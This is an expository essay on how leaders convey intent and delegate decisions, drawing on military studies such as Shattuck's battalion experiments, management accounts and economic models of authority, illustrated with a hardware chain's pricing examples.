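A subordinate can explain his own plan well and still misjudge what the leader would want when it fails. Lawrence Shattuck, a professor at the US Military Academy, tested this in four American battalions and published the results in 2000. Each battalion commander received an order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. He had a week to write his own order, including a statement of intent. His four company commanders then had a week to write their own orders and explain them to him.

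Shattuck's team next prepared two surprises for each battalion. In one, the companies couldn't carry out their assigned task but could still serve the battalion commander's wider aim. In the other, they had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. The statements of intent contained enough information to decide what to do in both situations. Each battalion commander said what he would expect his company commanders to do, and they separately said what they would do. He then judged whether their answers matched his own. This comes close to measuring the informed choice directly, because the leader decides from the same facts as the subordinate.

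Sixteen company commanders each faced two surprises, making 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged that the response matched their intent in 17 of them, or 53 per cent. In three of these, the company commander had misread the information and arrived at the right action by luck. In another three, the battalion commander accepted an action substantially different from his own because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Excluding those six leaves 11 matches, or 34 per cent of the 32 episodes.

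The company commanders whose decisions matched their commander's began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They went back to the statement of intent and recognised that they would have to coordinate with their neighbours before acting. Those whose decisions didn't match generally didn't refer to the intent. Some also made tactical errors, such as moving a company when the enemy would have hit it on the way. A few wouldn't act without more information, and others overlooked information they had. Several stuck to their assigned task while an unexpected event nearby threatened the whole battalion. Sometimes the two commanders meant different things by a term such as "delay". A clearer statement of intent would have prevented only some of these failures. For example, the officer who misjudged how long his company needed to move may have fully understood his commander.

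The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months. Those with longer service did not seem to match more often, but 16 people are too few to reveal anything but a strong link. The 34 per cent is also imprecise. A rough 95 per cent interval runs from 20 to 52 per cent if the 32 episodes are independent, but eight of them come from each battalion. If answers within a battalion had a correlation of just 0.1, the episodes would carry about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the interval would run from about 17 to 57 per cent. Shattuck also had no group that worked without a statement of intent, so his results don't show how much the statements helped. They do give good reason to doubt that a written intent and a briefing of the plan are enough.

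Later studies have looked for ways to improve understanding. In *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007) asked people in a simulated law-enforcement task to rank possible courses of action, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. Their results support the idea that a leader is easier to interpret when she states her values explicitly. The director's $30 similarly lets the manager rank two prices when both bring in customers and profit.

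*Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) tests discussion as a way to share a leader's intent. It distinguishes explicit intent, which the leader writes down, from implicit intent, the expectations and limits she leaves unsaid. Two leaders could therefore write identical statements and want different things. In the study, 166 soldiers were divided into 49 teams, and each team's leader described a situation and then changed it with a series of "what if" questions. When a soldier answered, the leader was supposed to ask for his reasoning and explain where her own differed. After 45 to 75 minutes, the soldiers' answers to a questionnaire matched their leaders' significantly better than before, and 70 per cent said they had learned something about the leader's intent.

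This study had no comparison group, so part of the improvement may have come from answering similar questions twice. Also, some of the leaders were officers whom the researchers had picked at random to play the part for the session. A questionnaire is an easier test than Shattuck's surprises. Results were less encouraging in an experiment at Fort Knox, described in *Battle Command Teams' Workload*, where objective measures of agreement between team members were low and did not improve as the experiment went on. Agreement was highest at the least experienced level of command. The researchers couldn't clearly explain the lack of improvement because of the way the experiment was set up.

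The "what if" method is simple enough for the sales director to try by phone. After the manager has explained his plan, she could ask what he would do if the rival's owner offered him the stock, or if a supplier ran out. When his answer surprises her, one of them has learned something, quite possibly the director. She could also repeat Shattuck's exercise as a routine check. Training can give people a shared outlook that a single conversation can't.

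### Sharing what the leader knows

Even a manager who understands the purpose will get the price wrong if he doesn't know about the head office advertisements. In *Team of Teams* (2015), Stanley McChrystal describes how he tried to deal with this problem on a large scale in the American special operations task force he commanded against al-Qaeda in Iraq. His units were individually excellent but told each other little. One team might capture documents that another needed, and the documents would sit in a bag until it was too late to use them. McChrystal turned a daily briefing for senior staff into a video conference that thousands of people joined, including junior analysts and officials from other agencies. Analysts presented their findings, and he questioned them in front of everyone so that people heard his reasoning as well as his conclusions. He also sent members of one team to work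 in another for months at a time.

He then stopped requiring his own approval for many decisions. Subordinates had been waking him at night to authorise raids, and he realised that he usually knew no more than they did and only added delay. He expected their decisions to be faster but somewhat worse, and says they were both faster and better. By his account, the task force went from fewer than twenty raids a month in 2004 to about 300 a month in 2006.

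McChrystal reports an audience of 7,000 for the daily briefings. If each person listened for an hour, the briefings took 7,000 working hours a day. A hardware chain would do better to send its managers a short list of what head office plans to advertise, buy and close. Sharing so much information also makes leaks more likely, and it doesn't correct a manager's bias.

David Marquet, who took command of the American submarine USS Santa Fe in 1999, describes a change that sent information in the opposite direction, with the crew telling him about decisions before acting on them. He had spent a year studying a different submarine and knew the Santa Fe less well than its crew did. In *Turn the Ship Around!* (2012), he recalls a drill in which the crew shut down the reactor and ran the ship on a small electric motor. He told the officer in charge to go "ahead two-thirds". The officer passed the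 order on, but the helmsman did nothing because that motor had no two-thirds setting. When Marquet asked, the officer said he had known this but had repeated the order because the captain gave it.

Marquet concluded that he had to stop giving orders that people would follow even when they knew better. He asked his officers to tell him what they intended to do instead of requesting permission, in the form "Captain, I intend to submerge the ship". He would usually answer "Very well". At first he had to ask questions before he could agree, so he told them to include the answers. An officer would then add that the water was deep enough, that everyone was below and that the crew had prepared the ship to dive.

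This is a repeat-back that comes just before the action, when the officer knows the actual circumstances. He has to think the decision through himself, and the captain can still supply a fact the officer lacks. Marquet insists that it works only if the crew are technically competent to decide and know what the organisation is for. He reports that the ship went from one of the worst in the fleet to one of the best, and that the number of sailors re-enlisting rose from three in a year to more than thirty.

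Both books are leaders' own accounts of their successes, and neither has a control group. McChrystal's force gained better surveillance over the same period, and a count of raids doesn't measure how many were worthwhile. A ship that starts near the bottom of the fleet is likely to improve somewhat under any competent captain. Leaders who tried the same methods and failed are less likely to have written books. The accounts are more useful for showing how a leader can share information than for estimating how much she will gain by it.

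Better data for comparison come from business. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, studied American and European manufacturers. They reasoned that a plant manager solves more problems himself if he can look things up, and refers more to head office if he can reach it easily. They measured autonomy by asking, for example, how much a plant manager could invest without approval. Plant managers had more autonomy where software gave them production, stock and sales data. Both managers and workers had less autonomy where plants had internal computer networks, which mainly made communication easier.

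Firms choose their technology, so those that trusted their managers might also have been the ones that bought them better software. Bloom and colleagues therefore used differences in adoption that came from a firm's distance from where the software originated, and from telephone and data costs that varied with regulation. The results became stronger, but they depend on the assumption that distance and regulation affect autonomy only through technology. The study also measured who made decisions, but not whether the decisions improved.

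The same thing happened in Sigg's German divisions, where radio let senior officers direct their juniors more closely. McChrystal had far better communications and could watch raids live on a screen, but he used the equipment mainly to inform people below him. He describes his rule as "eyes on, hands off". A sales director who can see every till in real time will face the same temptation to intervene. If she wants the manager to go on deciding, she can share her data with him and let him set the prices.

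### When each unit follows the purpose alone

By contrast, Moshe Dayan, the Israeli chief of staff, gave his commanders a great deal of freedom during the Sinai campaign of 1956. He described pointing out the Suez Canal on a map, telling a commander to get there within 48 hours and warning him not to ask for more men or vehicles. This left Dayan almost no way to influence the battle. Once, a brigade watched while two others fought to capture an objective. He admitted afterwards that with so much improvisation and so little control, "our capacity for misadventure" had no limit.

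In *Beyond Auftragstaktik*, Lythgoe (2020) uses Israel's 1956 and 1967 wars to argue against delegating decisions to the lowest possible level. In 1956, Israeli brigades failed to support one another, and some fired on their own side. The army then gave divisional headquarters more control, and in 1967 it won decisively. One division improvised its way along the Sinai coast that year, while another carried out a tightly planned attack on a fortified position, and both succeeded. The comparison is suggestive, but the wars differed in other ways, such as Israel's destruction of most of Egypt's air force on the first morning of the 1967 war.

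People on the same level can all know the leader's purpose without knowing each other's plans. The brigade that stood and watched in 1956 knew what Dayan wanted but lacked an agreed way of working with the other two brigades. The two regional managers in the earlier pricing example had a similar problem, since each needed to know what the other would charge. Shattuck's successful company commanders seem to have understood this problem when they said they would talk to their neighbours first.

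Lythgoe finds the same mixture of freedom and coordination in the German crossing of the Meuse at Sedan in 1940, a favourite example of Auftragstaktik. General Heinz Guderian's corps had planned and rehearsed the crossing in detail. One divisional commander then pushed on through the night without orders, as Guderian's intent encouraged him to do. This left his infantry exposed in a narrow strip with no tanks. Guderian hurried back to get tanks across the river, and they only just reached a vital ridge before the French. The advance depended on initiative, but it could have ended in disaster without someone who saw the whole battle and could move the tanks.

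Lythgoe also argues that shared understanding breaks down over time. A leader bases her intent on how she expects events to unfold, and when they unfold differently, subordinates who once agreed begin to act on different assumptions. He proposes a cycle in which the leader coordinates plans, passes on information, lets subordinates act and then uses their reports to coordinate again. He supports this proposal with selected battles but does not test it. He accepts that American commanders more often keep too much control than too little.

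The director's statement to her managers can go out of date in the same way. She valued a regular customer at $30, but if an online competitor makes lost customers much harder to win back, the right figure by March may be $60. Charging $10.80 instead of $10.70 would then bring in $100 of extra margin but put off two customers worth $120 to the chain, so the manager should charge $10.70. Until she tells him the figure has changed, he will follow her intent faithfully and charge too much.

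## Building shared values and knowing their cost

A leader needs to put less in a statement of intent if her subordinates already share her values and see the business as she does. The US Forest Service came close to having such subordinates in the mid-twentieth century. In *The Forest Ranger* (1960), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman examined how it had achieved this.

### A scattered service that held together

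Kaufman studied five district rangers in different parts of the country. Each ran a stretch of national forest, where he sold timber, let ranchers graze their cattle, looked after campers and fought fires. He worked far from his superiors and lived among the people whose permits he controlled. Talking About Organizations' *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector*, a podcast episode on Kaufman's book, points out that the Forest Service could easily have lost control of these rangers, yet it stayed strongly unified.

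The Service decided as much as it could in advance, through a detailed manual and plans for each district. It also made departures from them hard to hide. Rangers kept a diary of each working day, and a false entry would have had to match their other reports and the work an inspector could see on the ground. Inspectors from higher offices examined each district in detail. Many had been rangers themselves, so rangers also learned from inspections how the Service wanted things done.

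Rangers would have resisted these controls more if they had not shared the Service's aims. The Service recruited mostly from forestry schools, trained the graduates in its own methods and filled its senior posts from within. A young forester could expect to spend his career among people like himself and to win promotion by impressing them. Kaufman found that rangers came to identify with the Service and mostly did what headquarters wanted because they wanted it too.

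Frequent transfers helped with both control and loyalty. A new ranger would discover anything odd his predecessor had done, and a man who moved every few years had little time to take the side of the local ranchers. But when he moved, he took his knowledge of the place with him. Suppose a regional manager's average squared error v falls from 0.04 in his first year in a town to 0.02 in the second and 0.01 after that. His bias starts at zero and grows by five cents a year as he makes friends there. The director's average yearly loss is 0.040 if she moves him every year, 0.0275 if she moves him every three years and 0.033 if she moves him every five. Three years is the best interval in this example, although a high cost of moving him could make it longer.

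Kaufman didn't compare the Service with another agency, and it used all its methods at once, so we can't tell from his study which of them mattered most. He worried that they worked too well, because people picked for their similarity and taught the same ways of working would tend to see a problem the same way, and might be slow to notice when those ways of working no longer suited it.

Later events partly bore him out. From the 1960s, environmental groups and new laws pressed the Service to give more weight to wildlife and wilderness. Ben Twight and Fremont Lyden surveyed district rangers in the 1980s and found that the rangers held similar values and remained committed to the Service's traditional goals. Twight and Lyden blamed the practices Kaufman had described, which they thought kept people sympathetic to environmental groups from being promoted. Their survey can't separate the Service's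 influence from that of the forestry schools, and people who choose forestry may share those values before any training.

The laws also changed who worked at the Forest Service. The Forest History Society (2018) traces some of the agency's later difficulties to the makeup of its staff, and describes how planning teams had to take on scientists from outside forestry. Tipple and Wellman (1991), in *Herbert Kaufman's Forest Ranger Thirty Years Later*, describe how environmental legislation and public involvement opened up a fairly closed organisation. In Kaufman's day about 90 per cent of rangers were white male foresters. Decades later only 40 per cent had trained as foresters, and more than 30 per cent were women. The Service had gained new kinds of knowledge, but it could no longer rely on shared training to make rangers decide alike.

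### A principle for cases nobody foresaw

A customer brings back a drill that broke a week after its guarantee ran out. The hardware chain's manual doesn't cover this, so the regional manager has to guess whether the director will back him if he replaces it. *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (Kreps, 1990) treats a company's culture as a principle for settling such questions, together with the means of communicating it. If everyone knows that the chain looks after regular customers, the manager can predict what the director will think of a free replacement, even if neither has considered such a case before.

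The director follows the principle to keep her reputation for doing so. Suppose she could save $1,000 by taking the cost of replacements out of the manager's bonus. Other managers would hear of it and stop looking after customers, which would cost the chain $200 a month and cancel the saving after five months. None of this requires anyone to care about customers. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) point out in *The Value of Corporate Culture* that culture in Kreps's theory changes people's incentives but not their preferences, while other economists think people come to hold the values as their own. The difference matters because a manager who follows the principle only for the sake of reputation can ignore it when nobody will hear about it.

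Managers can hold the director to her word only if they can tell when she has broken it, so the principle has to be simple. "Look after regular customers" is simple enough, but adding "unless the margin is too low" would leave room to argue about every case. But a simple principle sometimes gives the wrong answer. The chain may go on replacing drills for a builder who wears them out carelessly, because managers who don't know the facts would see a refusal as a broken promise.

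A shared principle may also settle only part of a dispute. In one experiment, researchers encouraged trading partners to state principles in their agreements. After an unforeseen change, more of these pairs settled on an efficient quality, but the partners still expected different prices, and the resulting conflicts prevented any lasting gain. Similarly, the director and the manager may agree that the customer should have a new drill but still quarrel over whose budget pays for it.

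### How people come to think alike

In *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, Van den Steen (2010) explains how people in a company come to hold the same beliefs, often without anyone intending it. Managers screen out applicants who disagree with them, applicants avoid firms whose methods they think are wrong, and those who join learn from the same experience.

Suppose half of all potential managers think customers care most about service, and the other half think it is price. The director thinks it is service and hires only people who seem to agree with her. If those who think it is price are half as likely as the others to apply, and she identifies an applicant's view correctly in four interviews out of five, then eight of every nine people she hires will agree with her, whether or not she is right about customers.

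A leader who decides what her managers try also limits what they learn. Managers who improve the service every year learn a lot about which services customers like, but almost nothing about what lower prices would have done. In Van den Steen's model, shared beliefs outlast the people who first held them, and are strongest among the more important employees and in older and more successful firms.

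His *Culture Clash*, from the same year, argues that a leader whose subordinates share her beliefs delegates more to them and monitors them less. They put more effort into carrying out decisions, coordinate faster and spend less time trying to influence one another. But they experiment less and collect less information.

For example, a director is 90 per cent sure that free delivery will pay, and would lose $8,000 by introducing it if she is wrong. A trial that would settle the question costs $1,000. If her managers agree with her, she doesn't run the trial, because a 10 per cent chance of avoiding the loss is worth only $800. A manager who thought free delivery was a mistake would put little effort into it until he saw proof. If winning him over is worth $2,000 to her, the 90 per cent chance that the trial will prove her right adds $1,800 to its value, so she runs it. An outsider who gave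 free delivery only an even chance of paying would value the trial at $4,000, and would think the company with like-minded managers reckless to skip it.

### Wanting the same end and misjudging the means

"Shared values" can mean shared goals or shared beliefs, and a subordinate can have one without the other. When the rival shop closes, an informed director would charge $10.80. A manager who cares as much as she does about keeping regular customers may charge $10.60 because he thinks a bigger increase would drive them away. A manager who shares her beliefs about those customers may charge $10.90 because of his bonus.

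Under the definition used so far, both are biased, and the well-meaning manager does more damage. His 20-cent error gives a loss of 0.04, against 0.01 for the colleague with the bonus. He is also easier to correct. He would raise his price if he saw sales figures from another town where a rival closed, whereas the colleague would stay at $10.90 because he never disputed the figures. But a workshop on caring for customers might lead the well-meaning manager to cut his price further.

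When a whole organisation shares a mistaken belief as well as a goal, few people are left to present evidence against that belief. Foresters in the Forest Service wanted healthy forests and long believed that this meant putting out fires. From 1935 until the 1970s, the Service aimed to control every fire by 10 a.m. on the day after it was reported. As a result, dead wood and young trees built up in many dry forests, and later fires burned hotter. By deciding as headquarters would have, rangers spread the mistake to every district.

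### How much alignment to pay for

Changing what people want takes time and money, and the effort is wasted if they would have made the same decision anyway. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (Ozbek, 2026) models a leader who can pay to reduce a subordinate's bias and to get better information. The subordinate sees the evidence and chooses between two actions.

Suppose customers complain about a power drill, and the regional manager must decide whether to withdraw it. Withdrawing a faulty drill saves the chain $10,000, and withdrawing a sound one costs it $2,500. The director would therefore withdraw the drill once the chance of a fault reached 20 per cent. The manager dislikes losing sales and waits until the chance reaches 60 per cent. The director can lower his threshold through training and supervision, at a cost of $100 per percentage point.

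| Chance of a fault | Expected gain from withdrawing | Cost of getting him to do it | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $1,250 | $3,000 | Let him go on selling |
| 50% | $3,750 | $1,000 | Lower his threshold to 50% |
| 70% | $6,250 | $0 | None needed |

With a 50 per cent chance of a fault, lowering his threshold to 40 per cent would cost her another $1,000 without changing his decision. Ozbek shows that, in general, the leader should either leave the bias alone or pay for the smallest change that alters the decision. In this example, it is worth paying when the chance of a fault is between about 38 and 60 per cent.

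When reducing bias becomes cheaper, information can become more or less valuable. Suppose the chance of a fault is 30 per cent, and a laboratory test would move it to 10 or 50 per cent with equal probability. If the director can't reduce the manager's bias, the test is worthless, because he will go on selling the drill whatever the result. If reducing his bias costs $100 a point, the test is worth $1,375, because she can then get him to act on a bad result. If reducing it cost nothing, the test would be worth only $625, because she could get him to withdraw the drill without testing it.

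These figures assume that she sees the test result before she pays to change him. If she had to train him beforehand, she would spend the $1,000 whatever the result, and the gain from the test and the training together would fall to $875. Building a culture is closer to this second case, because nobody can do it between a test result and a decision. But a culture serves many decisions, so she could spread its cost across them. The model also assumes that a leader can change what people want at a price she knows.

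### What surveys of companies show

In 2011, 85 per cent of the companies in the S&P 500 index described their values on their websites. About 80 per cent advertised innovation and 70 per cent integrity. Guiso and colleagues found no link between these claims and profits or stock market value, though companies that advertised integrity had more satisfied customers. In an earlier draft, they reported that the advertised values were unrelated even to the values the firms' own managers held.

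They got different results from a survey of some 410,000 full-time staff at 679 firms by the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers. One statement was "Management's actions match its words", which comes close to the reputation in Kreps's theory. Among the listed companies, those scoring one standard deviation higher on this statement had a Tobin's q (market value relative to the cost of a firm's assets) 0.19 standard deviations higher.

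Contented employees may give high marks to everything, so the researchers controlled for answers to a statement that should have little to do with integrity. The figure of 0.19 comes from using "This is a physically safe place to work" as the control. Using "I can be myself around here" instead raises it to 0.47. It also makes the link with return on sales statistically significant and changes the link with the number of job applicants from negative to positive. The size of any benefit is therefore very uncertain.

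The direction of cause is also uncertain. A profitable company can more easily keep its promises, and Van den Steen argues that performance may explain culture rather than the other way round. The firms had also applied for a place on a list of the best employers, so they were not typical. Guiso and colleagues accept that only a field experiment could convincingly show that integrity improves performance.

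Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim (2019), in *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance*, used the same institute's surveys of 456,666 employees at 429 listed companies over six years. They measured purpose by statements such as "My work has special meaning: this is not just a job". On its own, this measure had no relation to financial performance. From patterns in the answers, they identified two kinds of company with a strong sense of purpose. Employees in some also reported camaraderie, while those in others said that management made its expectations clear and knew where the company was going. Only the companies with clear management went on to perform better. A portfolio of their shares earned up to 7.6 per cent a year more than its risk would explain.

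The link came entirely from middle managers and salaried professionals. IESE Insight, a business school's magazine, suggests that this is because stock options guide people at the top and detailed contracts guide those at the bottom, while the middle ranks have neither. If so, a principle of the kind Kreps describes should matter most for the middle ranks. Gartenberg and colleagues take the pattern as evidence that good results don't simply create a sense of purpose, since success should affect executives and salespeople most. This argument is reasonable, but the researchers separated clarity from camaraderie only after the simpler test had found nothing, and some other feature of well-run companies might explain the result.

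In a follow-up that ProMarket (2021) describes, clarity of purpose weakened further down the hierarchy in listed companies but not in private ones.

### An experiment with purpose

Luigi Zingales, one of the economists who had pointed to the need for a field experiment, later worked on one about a related question, reported in *Meaning at Work* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2025). The researchers worked with a consumer goods multinational that was offering its staff a programme called Discover Your Purpose. They randomly chose half of 2,976 office workers in 14 countries to be invited, and about two thirds of those invited took part. Participants spent two weeks on readings and exercises, then a day in a workshop telling one another stories from their lives. Each wrote a sentence about their purpose and considered whether their present job offered a way to pursue it.

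Some evidently decided that it did not, as the invitation raised the yearly rate of leaving from 13.2 to 16 per cent. It also reduced the share of staff rated below standard by 2.6 percentage points; in the control group before the experiment, that share was 10.4 per cent. About half of the reduction came from weak performers leaving and half from people who stayed and did better. The programme cost about $1,100 per participant, including about $400 in lost working time and $700 to replace the extra leavers. The firm's estimated return was 3.8 per cent if the better performance lasts one year and 72 per cent if it lasts two.

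Strong performers were more likely to sign up for the programme, and people who attended were more likely to stay than those who didn't. Anyone who compared the two groups in the company's records would have concluded that the programme helped to keep staff, when it caused some of them to leave.

Participants looked for their own purpose and weren't asked to adopt the company's, but they reported afterwards that their goals overlapped more with the company's. Part of that change may reflect who answered the survey, because some people with little attachment to their jobs had already left and fewer than half of those who received it replied. The programme gave the firm a workforce that fitted it better, partly through the self-sorting in Van den Steen's model. The experiment didn't test whether training people in a leader's values makes them decide as she would.

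### When agreement stops being informative

Suppose nine regional managers each judge correctly 70 per cent of the time whether a new service will be profitable. If they judge independently, the majority will be right 90 per cent of the time. If they all repeat one opinion, the majority will be right only 70 per cent of the time, so the director learns no more from nine managers than from one.

She can look for signs of this in their decisions. If every manager charges within a few cents of $10.50 for drill bits although no rule requires it, they are probably following custom and ignoring what they know about their towns. She can also ask when the company last ran a trial that might have proved a shared belief wrong, and what happened to the last objection from outside. If managers tend to tell critics that outsiders don't understand the business, they may be as slow to learn from those critics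 as the Forest Service was to learn from environmental groups.

People may also defend a practice they no longer believe in. Li and Van den Steen (2019), in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, show how shared beliefs can give rise to norms that people then enforce against their own views, especially in organisations they want to belong to. The director could compare what managers tell her in meetings with their answers to an anonymous poll. If most of them privately doubt that free delivery pays but still criticise a colleague for dropping it, they are enforcing a norm after losing the belief behind it. Fear of disagreeing with her could also explain the difference between what they say in meetings and in the poll.

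It is also worth checking who has left. If the managers who questioned free delivery have all gone, agreement within the company will have risen without anyone changing their mind.

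## Leaving the decision with the subordinate

A sales director can hire a manager who shares her values, explain the purpose to him and tell him to decide, yet still end up making the decisions herself. If she overrules him whenever she thinks she knows better, he has less reason to find out what she doesn't know. An earlier example from Aghion and Tirole's model assumed that the leader and her subordinate each had a fixed chance of being informed, but the model's main result is about what happens when each chooses how hard to look for information.

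### Why a subordinate stops looking

Suppose the regional manager is looking for a site for a new shop. The best site for the chain is worth $10,000 to the director. The manager's favourite is the same site in four cases out of five and is worth nothing to the director otherwise, so it is worth $8,000 to her on average. Most other sites would lose money, so neither of them would pick a site without studying the town.

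The manager and the director each decide how hard to study the sites, without seeing what the other does. As in the earlier example, she chooses if she is informed and otherwise approves what he recommends, so his search affects the choice only when she is uninformed. E is again her chance of being informed, and e is his. He raises e until the cost of a small increase equals the expected gain, which is the increase in e times (1 − E) times the value to him of getting his favourite. If that value is $1,000 and his search costs him $500 × e², then e = 1 − E.

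Her average gain is E × $10,000 + (1 − E) × e × $8,000. The table's last column shows what she would gain if he always found his favourite, no matter how often she was informed.

| She is informed | He is informed | Her average gain | Her gain if he never cut back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| 25% | 75% | $7,000 | $8,500 |
| 50% | 50% | $7,000 | $9,000 |
| 75% | 25% | $8,000 | $9,500 |
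| 100% | 0% | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The leader must be informed more than three quarters of the time to do better than if she knew nothing, even before counting the time she spends. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect leaders to keep decisions they know very well from experience, such as those about a company's core business.

The director can't solve the problem just by deciding not to look. Even if the manager always found his favourite, she could gain $2,000 on average by learning which site was best for the chain. Suppose looking costs her $6,000 × E², where E is her chance of becoming informed. She would then look hard enough to be informed one time in six. Expecting this, he would search a little less, which would give her more reason to look. They settle where each is informed half the time. She gains $7,000 and spends $1,500 of her time, leaving $5,500.

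She can do better by supervising more people. Suppose she takes on another manager, who is looking for a site in a different town, and the cost of her time depends on the total attention she gives to both. She is now informed about each town only one time in eight, so each manager searches harder and is informed seven times in eight. Each town brings her $7,375, and her time costs $375 in all. If the new manager costs $5,000 to employ, hiring him gains her $3,875. She would lose $1,000 by hiring him if both managers were still informed only half the time.

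Aghion and Tirole conclude that a leader should take on more subordinates than would be worthwhile if the subordinates' behaviour stayed the same. Playing golf would be a less effective way to keep herself from checking their proposals, because she could always skip a round. An urgent deadline, like a heavy workload, leaves her less time to investigate before she has to approve something.

The argument applies to work where nobody knows the right answer beforehand. It does not apply to clear wrongdoing such as embezzlement, where closer checking makes people behave better.

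A subordinate may also hold back information that would make the leader's own search easier. In the model, he helps her if the share of his favourite option's value that he expects to get from her choice exceeds his own chance of being informed. A manager who is informed half the time will tell her which sites are worth studying if he expects her choice to give him 80 per cent of the value of his favourite site, but not if he expects only 30 per cent.

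### A promise the leader can break

In the example with one manager, the director would do better to give up the right to choose the site. She would have no reason to look, the manager would always find his favourite, and she would gain $8,000 instead of $5,500. A company can give up a decision for good by selling the division that makes it, but inside a firm the director can usually take back whatever she has delegated.

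George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy start from this difficulty in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999). They treat a subordinate's authority as the leader's promise not to overrule him, which he can rely on only if she would lose by breaking it. Dessein and Holden describe Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's model as a repeated version of Aghion and Tirole's, in which a leader's concern for her reputation can sustain delegation that would fail if she and the subordinate dealt with each other only once.

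Suppose the director learns by chance that the manager has picked a site worth nothing to the chain, and she knows which site is worth $10,000. Overruling him gains her $10,000 now. If her managers then stop trusting her, she gets $5,500 instead of $8,000 from each later decision, a loss of $2,500 each time. If later losses count as much as immediate gains, she comes out ahead by overruling him when fewer than four such decisions remain. Her promise is therefore weakest when she is about to leave, when such decisions are rare, or when one case matters far more than the rest. The promise also depends on what she knows, because she would not have been tempted to overrule him if she had never heard about the better site.

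### Why leaders hold on to decisions

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2012), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a laboratory game. A leader and a subordinate had to choose one of 36 cards. One lay face up and paid each of them 10 points. Among the 35 face-down cards, one paid the leader 40 points, another paid the subordinate 40, and the rest paid nothing. In each round, the leader first decided whether to keep the right to pick the card or give it to the subordinate. Each player then chose a chance of seeing all the cards, from 0 to 100 per cent. A 50 per cent chance cost 6.25 points and certainty cost 25. The player without the right to pick could only recommend a card.

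In two versions of the game, the subordinate's favourite card paid the leader 35 points, so she lost little by letting him choose, and theory predicted that she would always delegate. Leaders delegated in only 36 per cent of rounds in one version and 43 per cent in the other. Those who delegated earned 30 and 45 per cent more, respectively, than those who didn't. Low expectations of subordinates' effort don't fully explain the leaders' reluctance to delegate. By their own expectations, they would have earned more by delegating in 68 per cent of the cases in which they kept the decision in one version, and in 92 per cent in the other. Leaders still delegated only about 56 per cent of the time in the second half of a 50-round game, despite the extra practice and a larger reward for delegating.

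Leaders seem to have disliked seeing a subordinate overrule them. Some delegated, saw the cards and then watched the subordinate choose his own favourite. They were less likely to delegate in the next round than leaders who got the same card without seeing the others. In another version, leaders could not look at the cards if they delegated. They delegated in 67 per cent of rounds, compared with 41 per cent in a similar version where they could look, even though they gained less by delegating.

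Fehr and colleagues think leaders feared regret. A leader who sees the cards after delegating knows that she could have had her favourite. The researchers treated turning down small gambles as a sign of regret aversion, and people who turned down more of them also delegated less. But refusing gambles can reflect other kinds of caution, so the evidence about regret is weaker than the evidence that leaders disliked being overruled.

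The earlier estimate that people value the right to decide at about 17 per cent of the money at stake comes from *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013), by some of the same researchers. The leader named the least effort from the subordinate for which she would hand over a decision. At that level, keeping the decision and handing it over should have been equally attractive to her. Each option amounted to a gamble with known chances of known payments to both players. The researchers later showed her the same gambles without mentioning leaders or delegation, and asked what certain sum she would accept in place of each.

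If a leader valued the gamble from keeping the decision at 150 points and the one from handing it over at 175, she was giving up 25 points to decide. The 17 per cent figure is the average of such differences. Of the 69 leaders, 83 per cent put a positive value on deciding and 16 per cent a negative one. Doubling the payments roughly doubled the value they put on deciding, which suggests that the effect could matter outside the laboratory. They also valued deciding more when their interests were closer to the subordinate's, so leaders may be especially unwilling to give up decisions that they could safely delegate.

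Dessein and Holden show that this taste for deciding does the most harm at the top of a hierarchy. Suppose the director wants prices 15 cents above what the chief executive would choose if informed, and the regional manager wants them another 15 cents higher. The manager always knows the right price, the director knows it half the time, and the chief executive doesn't know it. An uninformed leader who sets the price herself has an average loss of 0.083, as in the worked example. A director who doesn't know the price can reduce her loss to about 0.023 by leaving the decision to the manager.

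The chief executive saves less by delegating to the director. Half the time the director sets a price 15 cents too high for him, and half the time she passes the decision on and the manager sets one 30 cents too high. His average loss is 0.056, a saving of only 0.027. If each of them enjoys deciding as much as a saving of 0.04, the director will delegate but the chief executive won't. On average, the price would suit even the chief executive better if the decision started with the director. Dessein and Holden therefore find that, under certain conditions, a company should remove layers at the top first as its managers' taste for power grows.

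### How subordinates respond to control

Fehr and colleagues found that subordinates without the right to decide did not search at all in about 30 to 50 per cent of cases. This almost never made sense financially, because a 5 per cent chance of seeing the cards cost only 0.06 points. Others searched more than was worthwhile, so average effort was close to the theoretical optimum. A director who looked only at the average would miss the managers who had given up. Players with the right to decide usually searched too hard. In one version, leaders who kept that right chose an average chance of 66 per cent, when about 55 per cent would have been best for them.

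Subordinates may also work less when they think the wrong person is in charge. Herz and Zihlmann (2024), in *Perceived Legitimacy and Motivation Effects of Authority*, used the same game with 202 participants, half of them subordinates. The leader's favourite card paid the subordinate 35 points in one version and 20 in the other. When the leader kept the decision, the subordinate could gain the same amount by searching in both versions, because his search mattered only if she had not seen the cards. But the share of subordinates who thought they should have the decision rose from 5 per cent in the first version to 66 per cent in the second.

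Their effort fell by about 7 per cent. A drop this small could be due to chance, but the subordinates whose opinion of the arrangement worsened most also tended to reduce their effort most. In Fehr and colleagues' data, effort fell by 35 per cent between equivalent versions, also with borderline statistical significance. The lower payment may have affected effort by making the result seem unfair, whatever subordinates thought about who should decide.

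A leader can also discourage subordinates by requiring a minimum level of performance. In the experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006), the leader could set a minimum before the subordinate chose how much to do for her. Most subordinates did less when she set one, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw it as a sign of distrust. *Distrust* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2004), an earlier version of the paper, reported that most leaders chose not to set a minimum.

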